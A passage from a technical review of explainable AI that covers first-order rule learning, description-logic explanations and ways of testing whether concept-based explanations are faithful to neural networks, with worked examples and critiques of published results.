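$$\begin{aligned}\text{face}(F)\leftarrow\ &\text{has}(F,A),\ \text{eyes}(A),\ \text{has}(F,B),\ \text{nose}(B),\ \text{has}(F,C),\ \text{mouth}(C),\\ &\text{above}(A,B),\ \text{above}(B,C)\end{aligned}$$

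The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". An image $F$ is a face if it has eyes above a nose and that nose is above a mouth.

One could instead add "a nose is above a mouth" as another true-or-false column. This works for faces, which have one nose and one mouth, but fails when an image contains several objects of the same kind. Suppose we want photographs in which the same hull is on the sea and under a crane. A photograph with one hull at sea and another on a trailer under a crane makes both "a hull is on the sea" and "a hull is under a crane" true, although neither hull meets both conditions. A first-order rule avoids this by using the same variable for the hull in both conditions.

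### Learning a rule from facts

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns first-order rules from examples. In the formal definition in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026), the learner receives background facts $B$, positive examples and negative examples, and looks for a set of rules $P$ such that $B$ and $P$ together imply every positive example and no negative one.

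The next table has one positive and two negative examples for the face rule. To keep it short, the eyes count as one part.

| Picture | Parts from top to bottom | Example | Background facts about position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eyes, nose, mouth | positive | eyes above nose, nose above mouth, eyes above mouth |
| 2 | eyes, mouth, nose | negative | eyes above mouth, mouth above nose, eyes above nose |
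| 3 | nose, eyes, mouth | negative | nose above eyes, eyes above mouth, nose above mouth |

Aleph, a widely used ILP program, picks a positive example and writes the most specific rule that covers it. For picture 1, this rule contains all three facts about position. Aleph then searches for a more general rule that uses only some of these conditions. It can drop "eyes above mouth", because picture 2 still fails "nose above mouth" and picture 3 still fails "eyes above nose". Dropping either of the remaining conditions would make the rule cover one of the scrambled faces, so the result is the rule above. Aleph repeats the procedure for any positive examples that this rule doesn't cover.

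The result depends on the negative examples. Without picture 3, "nose above mouth" would have been enough. The result also depends on the background facts being complete, because ILP programs usually treat any fact that isn't listed as false. If a concept detector misses the nose in a photograph, the rule will treat the face as having no nose.

### Rules for a network that recognises faces

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) tested this approach with scrambled faces in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*. They removed the eyes, nose and mouth from photographs of faces and pasted in parts from other photographs, either in the right places or mixed up. Because both classes contain pasted parts, a network can't tell them apart by traces of editing. Three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50), trained on about 18,000 of these images, each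 classified more than 99% of the 1,998 test images correctly.

The background facts come from small detectors trained on the networks' activation maps, with about 450 labelled images for each part. Each detector marks the positions where it finds its part. A program then takes the centre of the largest marked region (or of each of the two largest, for the eyes) and compares the centres to work out which parts are above or to the left of others. The detectors' output overlapped modestly with the labelled regions, with an intersection over union of 0.23 to 0.35, but a rough outline can still have its centre in the right place.

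For each network, Aleph received the images on which the network was least confident, 50 that it had classified as faces and 50 that it had classified as scrambled. The rule for VGG16 requires a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. It doesn't need to mention eyes if the parts only trade places among the four original positions. With one part above the nose and the mouth below it, the nose and mouth must both be in their proper places, which leaves the upper two positions for the eyes.

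The rules agreed with VGG16 on 99.60% of the test images, with AlexNet on 99.05% and with ResNeXt on 99.75%. These figures are hard to interpret because the networks are so accurate. A rule that described the correct answers perfectly would agree with any of the three on more than 99% of the images, even if nobody had looked inside the network. The fewer than 20 images that each network got wrong would be more informative, but Rabold and colleagues don't report whether the rules make the same mistakes. (They also took the 100 images for Aleph from this test set, although that can't have changed the result much.)

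### Does the network use the relation?

The detectors identify the parts from the network's activations, but the relations "above" and "left of" come from the program that compares the parts' positions. Rabold and colleagues argue that a rule's predicates should reflect what a network can represent, and that the network's later layers can encode such relations. They are right, but a network that can encode a relation does not necessarily use it.

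The rule for AlexNet can reject a face with the nose and mouth swapped, even though it doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth. It requires some part that is above both the nose and the mouth and also to the left of the nose. The rejection depends on how the program defines "left of": a part counts as left of another only if their vertical distance is at most about twice their horizontal distance. Suppose the left eye is 2 units to the left of the nose and 3 units above it. Since 3 is less than 4, the eye is "left of" the nose. If we move the nose to the mouth's place, 5 units below the eye, the eye is no longer "left of" it, and the rule rejects the picture.

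If the definition allowed three times the horizontal distance, the eye would still count as left of the nose, and the rule would accept the swapped face. The factor of two therefore affects whether the rule is right, but it has no role in AlexNet's computation.

The network may also rely on absolute positions, such as a mouth in the lower part of the picture. Rabold and colleagues pasted the parts at the original places in each face, so such a network would give nearly the same answers as one that compares the positions of the nose and mouth. Moving whole faces up or down could distinguish the two. The relations, and therefore the rule's output, would stay the same, but a network that relies on absolute positions might change its prediction.

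### Rules that replace part of the network

Two approaches from 2026 also learn first-order rules, but neither explains an existing network. *HyDI* (Flügel and Mossakowski, 2026) combines rules with a network that classifies molecules. Molecules don't need concept extraction, because chemists already describe them as objects and relations. For example, the facts about methanol include that a single bond connects its carbon atom to its oxygen atom.

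The classes form a hierarchy, and the network predicts all the general ones. For each of the 825 most specific classes, an ILP program tries to learn rules directly from the molecules. HyDI uses a rule instead of the network if its F1 score on validation data is at least as high, which was the case for 314 classes. One of them is the pyrazoles:

$$\text{pyrazole}(M)\leftarrow \text{diazole}(M),\ \text{has}(M,A),\ \text{nitrogen}(A),\ \text{aromatic bond}(A,B),\ \text{nitrogen}(B)$$

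Imidazole is also a diazole, but its two nitrogen atoms aren't next to each other. As with the scrambled face, listing the parts isn't enough to tell the two compounds apart. The chemist can check the rule's condition, but "diazole" is still the network's prediction, and HyDI's explanation marks it as "not verified".

On the 314 classes with rules, the average F1 score falls from about 0.69 to 0.66. Flügel and Mossakowski describe the loss in performance as minimal because the average over all 1,808 classes falls only from 0.737 to 0.731, but the network still makes the predictions for the other 1,494 classes, so their scores cannot change. The loss may be acceptable in exchange for readable rules, because a chemist can find mistakes by reading them. For one class of steroids, for example, a rule omits the spatial arrangement that defines the class, and another adds an irrelevant condition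 about a neighbouring atom. But Flügel and Mossakowski state that rules learned from the molecules do not explain how the network works.

Gao and colleagues learn rules from images without labels for the objects in them. Their system, γILP, uses a pretrained encoder to turn each object into a vector and groups similar vectors into clusters. It trains the clusters together with a network whose weights can be read as rules. If the data includes no relations, the rules contain placeholders such as $p_1(X,Y)$. A language model then proposes a name for $p_1$ based on the images in the clusters for $X$ and $Y$.

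The experiments used pictures of coloured shapes, with 30 for training and 30 for testing in each of three tasks. In the best of ten runs, γILP reached 100% accuracy when the class depended on a single red object or a single triangle. When it depended on two pairs of objects, one matching in shape and colour and the other only in shape, accuracy was 75%, still the best of any method tested. After the language model had named the placeholders, the final rule for this task required two objects with the same shape but different colours. This rule accepts every correct picture but also some wrong ones, because it doesn't require the pair that matches in both shape and colour.

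Longer rules are also a problem for γILP. In another experiment, the constants were images of handwritten digits, and the relation "successor" was given. To recognise multiples of three, a rule has to say that a number is three steps after another multiple of three:

$$\text{fizz}(X)\leftarrow \text{fizz}(Y),\ \text{succ}(Y,Z_1),\ \text{succ}(Z_1,Z_2),\ \text{succ}(Z_2,X)$$

This requires four variables, and γILP didn't learn a complete set of rules within the time limit. The digits had no labels, but Gao and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten, which gave the system some information about them. The rules describe γILP's own clusters and predictions.

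### Ontologies and description logic

The background facts so far described individual images or molecules. Background knowledge can also be general, such as "every oak and every maple is a tree". If a network assigns the same class to pictures of oaks and pictures of maples, an explanation can then use the concept "tree" instead of listing both. An ontology combines general statements about classes and relations, which logicians call the TBox, with facts about individual things, called the ABox.

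Most ontologies use a description logic, a part of first-order logic restricted so that a program can always decide whether one statement follows from others. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) explain its notation in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* with a classic puzzle in which the learner has to find out what distinguishes two groups of trains. The solution is the class expression

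$$\exists\,\text{hasCar}.(\text{Closed}\sqcap\text{Short})$$

The symbol $\exists$ means that there is at least one, and $\sqcap$ means "and". The expression describes all trains that have at least one car that is both closed and short. A train with a long closed car and a short open car doesn't qualify. In first-order logic, the same condition on a train $x$ is

$$\exists y\ \big(\text{hasCar}(x,y)\wedge\text{Closed}(y)\wedge\text{Short}(y)\big)$$

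The shorter notation has no variables, which makes it easier to read but limits what it can express. In a basic description logic, one can state that an atom has a neighbour that has another neighbour, but not that the chain leads back to the starting atom, so one cannot distinguish a ring of atoms from a long chain.

Concept induction searches for a class expression that covers a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones. It works like ILP but produces a description-logic expression. Sarker and colleagues proposed using it to explain neural networks. Their first test used three photographs of outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three of indoor warehouses as negative ones. The facts were lists of the objects in each photograph, linked to an ontology of about 25,000 terms.

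The program DL-Learner returned ten expressions, including $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Window}$, $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Road}$ and $\forall\text{contains}.\neg\text{Floor}$ (nothing in the photograph is a floor). It also returned $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Transitway}$, although no photograph had the label "transitway", because the ontology classes roads as transitways. All ten expressions separate the six photographs perfectly, so we can't tell from this test which of them, if any, a network would use. Sarker and colleagues didn't use a network. They used the dataset's scene labels as if a network had produced them, which they describe as a first step.

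Their other tests show how much an explanation depends on its background knowledge. "Contains no furniture" wasn't enough by itself to distinguish warehouses from workrooms, because the ontology doesn't classify a shelf as furniture. "Contains a sentient agent" separated markets from warehouses and workrooms, but only because the labels left out a man driving a forklift in one of the warehouses.

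### From a neuron's images to an expression

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied concept induction to neurons inside a real network in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. The network recognises ten kinds of scene, such as streets and kitchens, and the layer they studied has 64 neurons. For each neuron, they used images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples and images that activated it to at most 20% as negative examples. The background knowledge was a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia, linked to the objects annotators had found in each image.

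The best expression for neuron 1 was "crosswalk". To test it, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues searched the web for this word and downloaded 186 new images. Of these, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the images found with other search terms. They accepted an expression if at least 80% of the images found by searching for it activated the neuron, and 20 of the 64 neurons had an accepted expression. A further set of images confirmed a significant difference in activation for 19 of these 20.

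Testing on new images is better than measuring overlap with the labels that produced the expression, as in the search for "and", "or" and "not" formulas. But the 80% condition doesn't take into account how often other images activate the neuron. "Building" met the condition for one neuron whose activation did not differ significantly between buildings and other things. The expressions also make little use of the logic, since they are mostly single class names, with a few pairs such as "footboard and chain". The background knowledge contains no relations between objects, such as "on" or "above".

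Concept induction found more confirmed labels than the alternatives. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to name neurons, had 5 distinct labels that passed both tests, and GPT-4 had 12. The comparison isn't quite even, because CLIP-Dissect works without annotations and chose from a vocabulary of only 20,000 words.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) uses the same procedure to study a known weakness of plant classifiers, which can often predict the class from a small patch of background. On one dataset with two classes, the classifiers were right about 86% to 92% of the time from only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. Background patches have no objects to name, so the researchers described them with measurements of edges, texture and shape, and divided each measurement into intervals. An expression can then state,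 for example, that a patch's response to a certain texture filter lies between 0.105 and 0.150.

The researchers analysed four network architectures on five datasets and took patches from five places in the image. An expression passed if images that matched it activated the neuron significantly more strongly than other images, with at least a medium-sized difference. The researchers could test 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a type of measurement on new images, and 13,164 of these pairs (27.4%) passed. Chance can't explain this, since it would lead only about 5% of pairs to meet the significance condition. But the researchers started with 105,000 pairs, and the search produced no testable expression for more than half of them, so only 12.5% of all pairs ended with a confirmed expression.

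The average success rate fell from 40.2% in the middle of the networks to 26.9% further on and 12.0% near the output. Some of this decline may come from the choice of measurements, because the researchers tested edges and one type of texture filter, the two most successful kinds, only in the middle layers. However, the rate for another group of texture measurements, tested at all three depths, also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%, so the measurements seem to describe the later layers less well.

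The success rate didn't follow the networks' reliance on background. It was lowest, at 19.2%, for a dataset on which the networks relied heavily on background, and highest, at 40.5%, for one on which they relied only moderately on it. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi acknowledge that their associations don't show which features influence the classification. The expressions are also harder to understand than "crosswalk", because few people can picture a filter response of 0.12, even though it has an exact definition.

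### Reading an ontology's concepts from the activations

Concept induction starts with a neuron and looks for an expression. Mapping networks, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite introduced in 2021, start with a concept from an ontology and look for it in the activations. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*. A mapping network is a concept classifier trained on the main network's activations. The researchers trained such classifiers for three networks, each of which recognises one type of train in artificial pictures. The ontology includes these definitions:

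$$\text{TypeB}\equiv\text{PassengerTrain}\sqcup\text{LongFreightTrain}$$
$$\text{LongFreightTrain}\equiv\text{LongTrain}\sqcap\text{FreightTrain}$$

Here $\equiv$ means "is the same as" and $\sqcup$ means "or". Suppose the main network assigns a picture to type B, and the mapping networks identify the train as both a long train and a freight train. A reasoner can then justify the output, because a train that is both is a long freight train, and every long freight train is of type B. For the three networks, the justifications were all correct for 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of pictures, respectively.

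The mapping networks needed few labelled examples and were most accurate for concepts relevant to the main network's task. This suggests that the main network represents the concepts its task requires. The information was often concentrated in very few neurons. For example, 2 of 10,480 activations were enough to detect an empty train with 99.4% accuracy.

The reasoner uses abduction to find this kind of justification, but the result differs from an abductive explanation, which guarantees the model's prediction. Here, the conclusion follows from the ontology's definitions, and would still follow if the main network had recognised the train by its colour. The justification therefore gives good reason to believe the picture shows a type B train, but it doesn't establish why the network predicted type B.

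Leite and colleagues later removed the need for an existing ontology. The mapping networks label the pictures with concepts, and an induction program learns definitions that reproduce the main network's outputs. In one experiment, the learned definitions agreed with the three networks on 98.7% to 99.7% of pictures. For type B, the program found "long freight train, or passenger train that isn't empty", which is almost the original definition. When the concepts described only wagons and not whole trains, agreement fell to between 94.6% and 98.2%.

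These definitions are learned from the network's outputs, so they are more closely connected to the network than the given ontology is. But the definitions in the first experiment matched the dataset's own definitions slightly better than they matched the networks, so, like the face rules, they may describe the task rather than how each network solves it.

### Asking a model to write its own axioms

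A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can write logical statements, so one can ask it to justify its classification. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. Each model received one or five example images for each of two to four classes and then classified a new image. In some conditions it gave only the class, and in others it added an explanation. The two most formal kinds of explanation were a set of IF–THEN rules and a set of description-logic axioms, which comprised general statements about the classes and facts about the new image.

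The average accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave only the class and 90.1% when they also had to write axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining and predicting together is harder than predicting alone. The results for the individual models support this less clearly:

| Model | Class only (%) | With IF–THEN rules (%) | With axioms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
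| Gemma 4 26B | 94.4 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 95.1 | 92.4 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 88.5 | 86.5 | 88.9 |

Most of the decline comes from Qwen, the smallest of the three models whose size is known. Without it, the average falls by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. LLaMA was slightly more accurate with axioms than without an explanation. All four models are older or smaller than the strongest models of 2026, which may do better at the task.

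The quality of the axioms is a more general problem. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking Mini, scored the explanations from 1 to 5. On logical coherence, the axioms averaged 2.97, while the IF–THEN rules averaged 4.72 and ordinary prose 4.84. On how well they covered the important things in the image, the axioms scored 2.31 and the other kinds of explanation between 3.6 and 3.7. Three researchers scored a sample of 192 answers and mostly agreed with the model's ranking.

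One advantage of axioms is that a reasoner can check whether the class follows from them, but Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues relied on the language model's scores and left this check to future work. Even a valid derivation would show only that the model's text is consistent with its answer, because the model writes the axioms and the class in the same response and need not derive the class from the axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite evidence that models' answers often don't depend on the reasoning they write down.

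## How is faithfulness to the original model tested?

The easiest test is fidelity, which requires only a collection of inputs and the model's predictions for them. Suppose a model predicts "ship" whenever the sea is present and ignores everything else. An analyst who doesn't know this proposes the rule "hull, therefore ship" and compares it with the model on 1,000 photographs:

| Photographs | Hull | Sea | Model | Rule |
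|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | yes | yes | ship | ship |
| 480 | no | no | not ship | not ship |
| 20 | yes | no | not ship | ship |
| 20 | no | yes | ship | not ship |

The rule has 96% fidelity, but it is wrong on all 40 photographs that show only a hull or only the sea. It agrees with the correct rule, "sea, therefore ship", on the other 960, so those photographs can't show which of the two is right. High fidelity is therefore only weak evidence that a rule describes the model correctly, although low fidelity proves that it doesn't. An analyst comparing two rules should measure fidelity on the photographs where the rules disagree.

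An explanation can also predict the same class as the network while differing greatly in the rest of its output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, show this with a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. Its final layer computes each class's score from the dot product of the activation vector with that class's weight vector. They kept the direction of each weight vector as a concept but replaced its length, the concept's importance, with a random number between 0 and 1. The resulting explanation still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of test images. But on average, 86% of the probability it assigned would have to move to other classes to match the network's probabilities.

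### Recovering the predictions from the concepts

Fidelity tests one particular rule. Completeness tests the list of concepts behind it, by measuring how much of the model's behaviour anyone could recover from the concept scores. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\big(M^{\text{head}}(g(s(x)))=y\big)-r}{P\big(M(x)=y\big)-r}$$

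Here $s(x)$ contains the concept scores of an input $x$, $y$ is the true class, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The function $g$ turns the concept scores back into an activation vector, and the supremum means we use the best possible $g$. A completeness of 1 means the concepts preserve the model's full accuracy, and 0 means the accuracy is no better than random guessing. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

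The concepts must be scored together because one can be useless without another. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept occurs independently in half of the inputs. Either concept alone predicts the output no better than chance, so its completeness is 0, but the two together have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues generalize this to $m$ concepts, where leaving out one makes the other $m-1$ useless.

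ConceptSHAP divides the credit among the concepts using Shapley values from game theory. A concept's score is the average amount by which adding it raises the completeness, over all possible orders of adding the concepts. In the example with two concepts, whichever is added second raises the completeness from 0 to 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

The definition of completeness compares the recovered predictions with the true classes, not with the model's own predictions. Suppose the model is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs and the recovered predictor is wrong on 10 different inputs. Completeness is then 1, although the two disagree on 20 inputs.

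Comparing with the model's predictions would fix this, but it still wouldn't show which concepts the model uses. In the 1,000 photographs above, the best guess from the hull alone matches the model's prediction 96% of the time, and a random guess matches it half the time. The completeness of "hull" is therefore $(0.96-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.92$, even though the model ignores hulls.

### When the recovery function is too flexible

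This measure requires training $g$, for which Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units. Kumar and Ahuja tested whether this measure, the one from ICE (the earlier factorisation method) and their own can detect a bad explanation. They applied each measure to an exact copy of the ResNet's final layer and to two versions with random parts. The table shows how often the recovered top class matched the network's.

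| Explanation | Yeh and colleagues' measure | ICE's measure | Kumar and Ahuja's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct directions, random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random directions and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On Yeh and colleagues' measure, random directions scored far higher than an exact copy of the layer. Different kinds of object probably give somewhat different values even along a random direction, and the recovery network, which has about a million parameters, can learn which values go with which class. A person reading the explanation can't do that, so the score is much too high.

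The 9% for the exact copy has a different cause: training must have failed to find the best possible $g$, which the definition requires, since a $g$ that recovers every prediction almost certainly exists here. A trained recovery function can therefore underrate good concepts as well as overrate bad ones. ICE's measure uses no trained recovery function and instead rebuilds the activation vector from the concept scores and runs the original head on it. But it never uses the importances, so it can't show that they are random.

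### A bound on what the concepts lose

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove how these quantities are related for methods that can rebuild the activation vector, such as matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders. Let $E$ compute the concept scores from an activation vector $a$, and let $D$ compute a reconstruction of $a$ from those scores. The framework uses three errors, each of which is a root mean square over the same distribution of inputs:

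| Error | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, RE | $a$ and its reconstruction $D(E(a))$ |
| Fidelity error, FE | The head's outputs for $a$ and for $D(E(a))$ |
| Completeness error, CE | The head's output for $a$ and the best estimate of it that any function can compute from $E(a)$ |

"Fidelity" here refers to the distance between outputs, not to the share of inputs with the same prediction. The theorem is

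$$\mathrm{CE}\ \leq\ \mathrm{FE}\ \leq\ L\cdot\mathrm{RE}$$

It assumes that the errors are finite and that the head is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning its outputs for two activation vectors differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the vectors. If the head computes one score from a weight vector $w$, then $L$ is the length of $w$.

Running the head on the reconstruction is one way to estimate the output from the concept scores, so the best way can't be worse. This gives the left inequality. To get the right inequality, we apply the Lipschitz condition to each input, square both sides, average over the inputs and take the square root.

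We can check the theorem on the harbour classifier with haze. Its head computes $3H+2S+C-2Z$, where $Z$ is 1 if the photograph is hazy and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tenth of the photographs are hazy, independently of what else they show, and the concepts capture everything except haze.

- The reconstruction is off by 1 in a tenth of cases, so $\mathrm{RE}=\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$.
- The head's output is off by 2 in the same cases, so $\mathrm{FE}=\sqrt{0.1\cdot 4}\approx 0.63$.
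- The best estimate from the concepts always subtracts the average effect of haze, 0.2, which gives $\mathrm{CE}=0.6$.
- The weight vector $(3,2,1,-2)$ has length $\sqrt{18}\approx 4.24$, so the upper bound is about 1.34.

Kůr and colleagues measured how tight the bound is for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using five extraction methods with up to 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. The bound is loose mainly because $L$ is based on the worst direction an error could take, while most of the real errors lay in directions that hardly affect the head. A flexible recovery function helped little with so few concepts, since new heads trained on the concept scores lowered the error by at most about 9%.

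In this framework, if the decoder and head are both linear, a single concept's contribution is the same whether the concept is added on its own or removed from the full set, and the contributions add up exactly to the score of the reconstruction. The worst-case check for the road example depends on this property. For a nonlinear decoder, the discrepancy has a bound, but in the experiments the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

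The three errors don't depend on what the concepts mean. For example, if we use as many random directions as there are neurons, we can almost certainly rebuild every activation vector exactly, so all three errors are zero. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

### What "sufficient" means when something is left over

The theorem bounds only an average error, so it does not establish that some concepts suffice, which is a claim about every case. In the haze example, the error is zero on 90% of the photographs and 2 on the rest, which gives a fidelity error of 0.63.

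The activation vector is the reconstruction plus this leftover, the residual $\rho$, so a linear head's score is the reconstruction's score plus $w\cdot\rho$. With hull and sea fixed, the reconstruction scores at least 5, and "ship" requires 4, so $\{H,S\}$ suffices for the real head only if the residual lowers the score by no more than 1. Haze lowers it by 2, so $\{H,S\}$ does not suffice for the real head.

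An analyst can calculate $w\cdot\rho$ for every photograph already in the collection. But nobody has a name for the residual, so the analyst can't add the condition to the rule in a form that people can check on a new photograph.

Some methods, such as multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), count the residual as one more concept. MCD represents a concept by several directions instead of one, and including the residual lets it rebuild every activation vector exactly. Kumar and Ahuja point out that nobody can show such a residual to a user as part of an explanation. A rule that includes it would combine hull and sea with whatever else the network has computed.

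### Adding up the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure with no trained part, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). Their argument is that the recovery function should be no more complicated than the calculation a reader would do. For each class $i$, SURF multiplies every concept score $p_{ik}$ by the importance $\alpha_{ik}$ given in the explanation, and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,p_{ik}$$

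It then compares these scores with the network's across all classes. One version of the measure averages the differences. The other converts the scores to probabilities and calculates the share of probability on the wrong classes, which is 0 for a perfect explanation and at most 1.

SURF was applied to seven extraction methods, with five concepts per class. Besides the methods already described, these include CDISCO, which finds concepts by singular value decomposition, and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that works on image segments. The table shows the share of probability that was misplaced for three networks and, for ResNet-50, how often the top class matched.

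| Method | Misplaced, ResNet-50 | Same top class, ResNet-50 | Misplaced, VGG11 | Misplaced, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MCD, without its residual | 0.43 | 99.4% | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| HU-MCD, without its residual | 0.38 | 99.7% | not tested | not tested |
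| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2% | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. As more concepts were extracted, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both soon levelled off. One reason Kumar and Ahuja give is that most methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the scores are unreliable on other images. This is a serious problem for class rules, because a rule for "ship" has to reject photographs of everything else.

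The conclusion is too harsh on some of the methods. CRAFT measures importance as a share of variance, which wasn't intended as a weight in a sum, and the scale of its concept scores is arbitrary. A poor SURF result for CRAFT shows that a reader can't calculate the class scores by adding up the explanation, but the concepts may still contain the information needed to calculate them. For MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja chose importances that suit their formula. They acknowledge that SURF applies only to the final linear layer and leave earlier layers to future work.

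### Changing a concept and observing the effect

All the measures so far compare outputs on unmodified inputs, so they can't separate two concepts that always occur together. We can separate them by editing the input. Suppose we remove only the hull from a photograph of a hull and the sea, and the model still predicts "ship". Under the rule "hull, therefore ship", the output should have changed, so this one edit refutes the rule, even if the collection contains no photograph of the sea without a ship.

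*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction between the causal concept effect, which is how an intervention changes a prediction, and the sensitivity that concept activation vectors measure, which is correlational. The intervention can also happen inside the network. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) defines a concept's faithfulness as the change in output from either slightly strengthening the concept in the activations or removing all information about it.

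An explanation has to predict correctly how the model's output changes, so a large change alone is not enough to confirm it. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, measures how a model's output differs between paired texts that differ in one concept. It then scores an explanation on error distance, which is the gap between the predicted and actual effects, and on order-faithfulness, which is how often the explanation ranks two changes correctly by their effect.

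The two scores can disagree. Suppose complaining about the service lowers a review's rating by 0.4 and complaining about the food lowers it by 0.1. An explanation that predicts 0.9 and 0.6 is off by 0.5 both times but ranks the two complaints correctly. One that predicts 0.25 and 0.26 is off by only about 0.15 each time but ranks them in the wrong order.

For each of their four concepts, Yeh and colleagues added five typical phrases to the end of every film review in the test set. They then recorded the average prediction, which was 0.516 on the unmodified reviews.

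| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP score | Average prediction afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

Every change has the expected sign, which is good evidence that the network responds to these phrases. But the ConceptSHAP ranking agrees with the ranking by size of change on only three of the six pairs of concepts, no better than guessing. Concept 2 has the highest score, yet concept 1 has by far the largest effect. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. That may be true, and it means that the most important concept for completeness needn't be the one whose change affects the output most.

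An intervention can also test whether a concept score depends on the right part of the picture. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masks the regions of a medical image relevant to a concept and checks whether the concept's score changes. Scores that relied on a medical segmentation model followed the evidence for lesions more closely on several datasets, while scores from a vision-language model were particularly consistent for blood vessels. The test covers only the step from image to concept, so a good result doesn't show that a classifier uses the concept.

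### Edits that leave the model's usual range

An intervention is only informative if the edited input still resembles something the model was built to handle. Consider a head that predicts "ship" when

$$s+5\max(0,\;0.2-h)\ \geq\ 0.5$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the hull and sea scores. Suppose the encoder never gives a real photograph a hull score below 0.3. The second term is then always 0, and the model depends only on the sea. Now take a photograph with $h=0.3$ and $s=0$, which the model rejects. Erasing the hull sets $h$ to 0, the left side becomes 1, and the prediction switches to "ship". The test suggests that the hull matters, although it makes no difference in any real photograph.

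Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, partly for this reason. They cite an attack in which researchers changed how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs and so hid its dependence on undesirable features. They also object that nobody knows what counts as deleting a concept. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and CRAFT sets the concept score to 0. Any of these changes can also affect other concepts. The choice of test can affect which method looks best. A deletion test had favoured HU-MCD over MCD, but SURF found this advantage only when both methods extracted few concepts.

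These objections apply most strongly to edits at an early layer, because a nonlinear head can respond to an unusual vector in ways that would not show up with any real image. SURF covers only the final linear layer, where deleting a concept changes each class score by a fixed weight times the amount removed, however unusual the edited vector is. Even there, the edited vector may not correspond to any possible photograph.

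Editing the photograph avoids unusual activation vectors if the result looks realistic, and it tests the encoder as well as the head. But it gives less control over the concepts. Removing the sea can leave the sea score positive, as it did in Canizales and colleagues' edited pictures of ships, so it is best to remeasure the concept scores after every edit. It also helps to make a control edit that changes something irrelevant by a similar amount, to show how much of the effect comes from editing itself.

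### Copying a shortcut faithfully

An explanation that passes all these tests can still describe a model that relies on the wrong thing. The method in *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes this easy to see because it builds a concept bottleneck model by reducing that model's disagreement with an existing model, the teacher.

AnyBottle starts with thousands of unnamed concepts from a sparse autoencoder and adds them to the bottleneck one at a time. In each round, it fits the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the concepts chosen so far and calculates the residual $R$, the part it can't fit. It shortlists concepts that are active where the teacher finds evidence and the bottleneck doesn't. From these it picks the concept with the highest score

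$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}$$

where $c_j$ lists the activations of concept $j$ on all inputs. In the first round there is no shortlist, and $R$ is the teacher's output minus its average.

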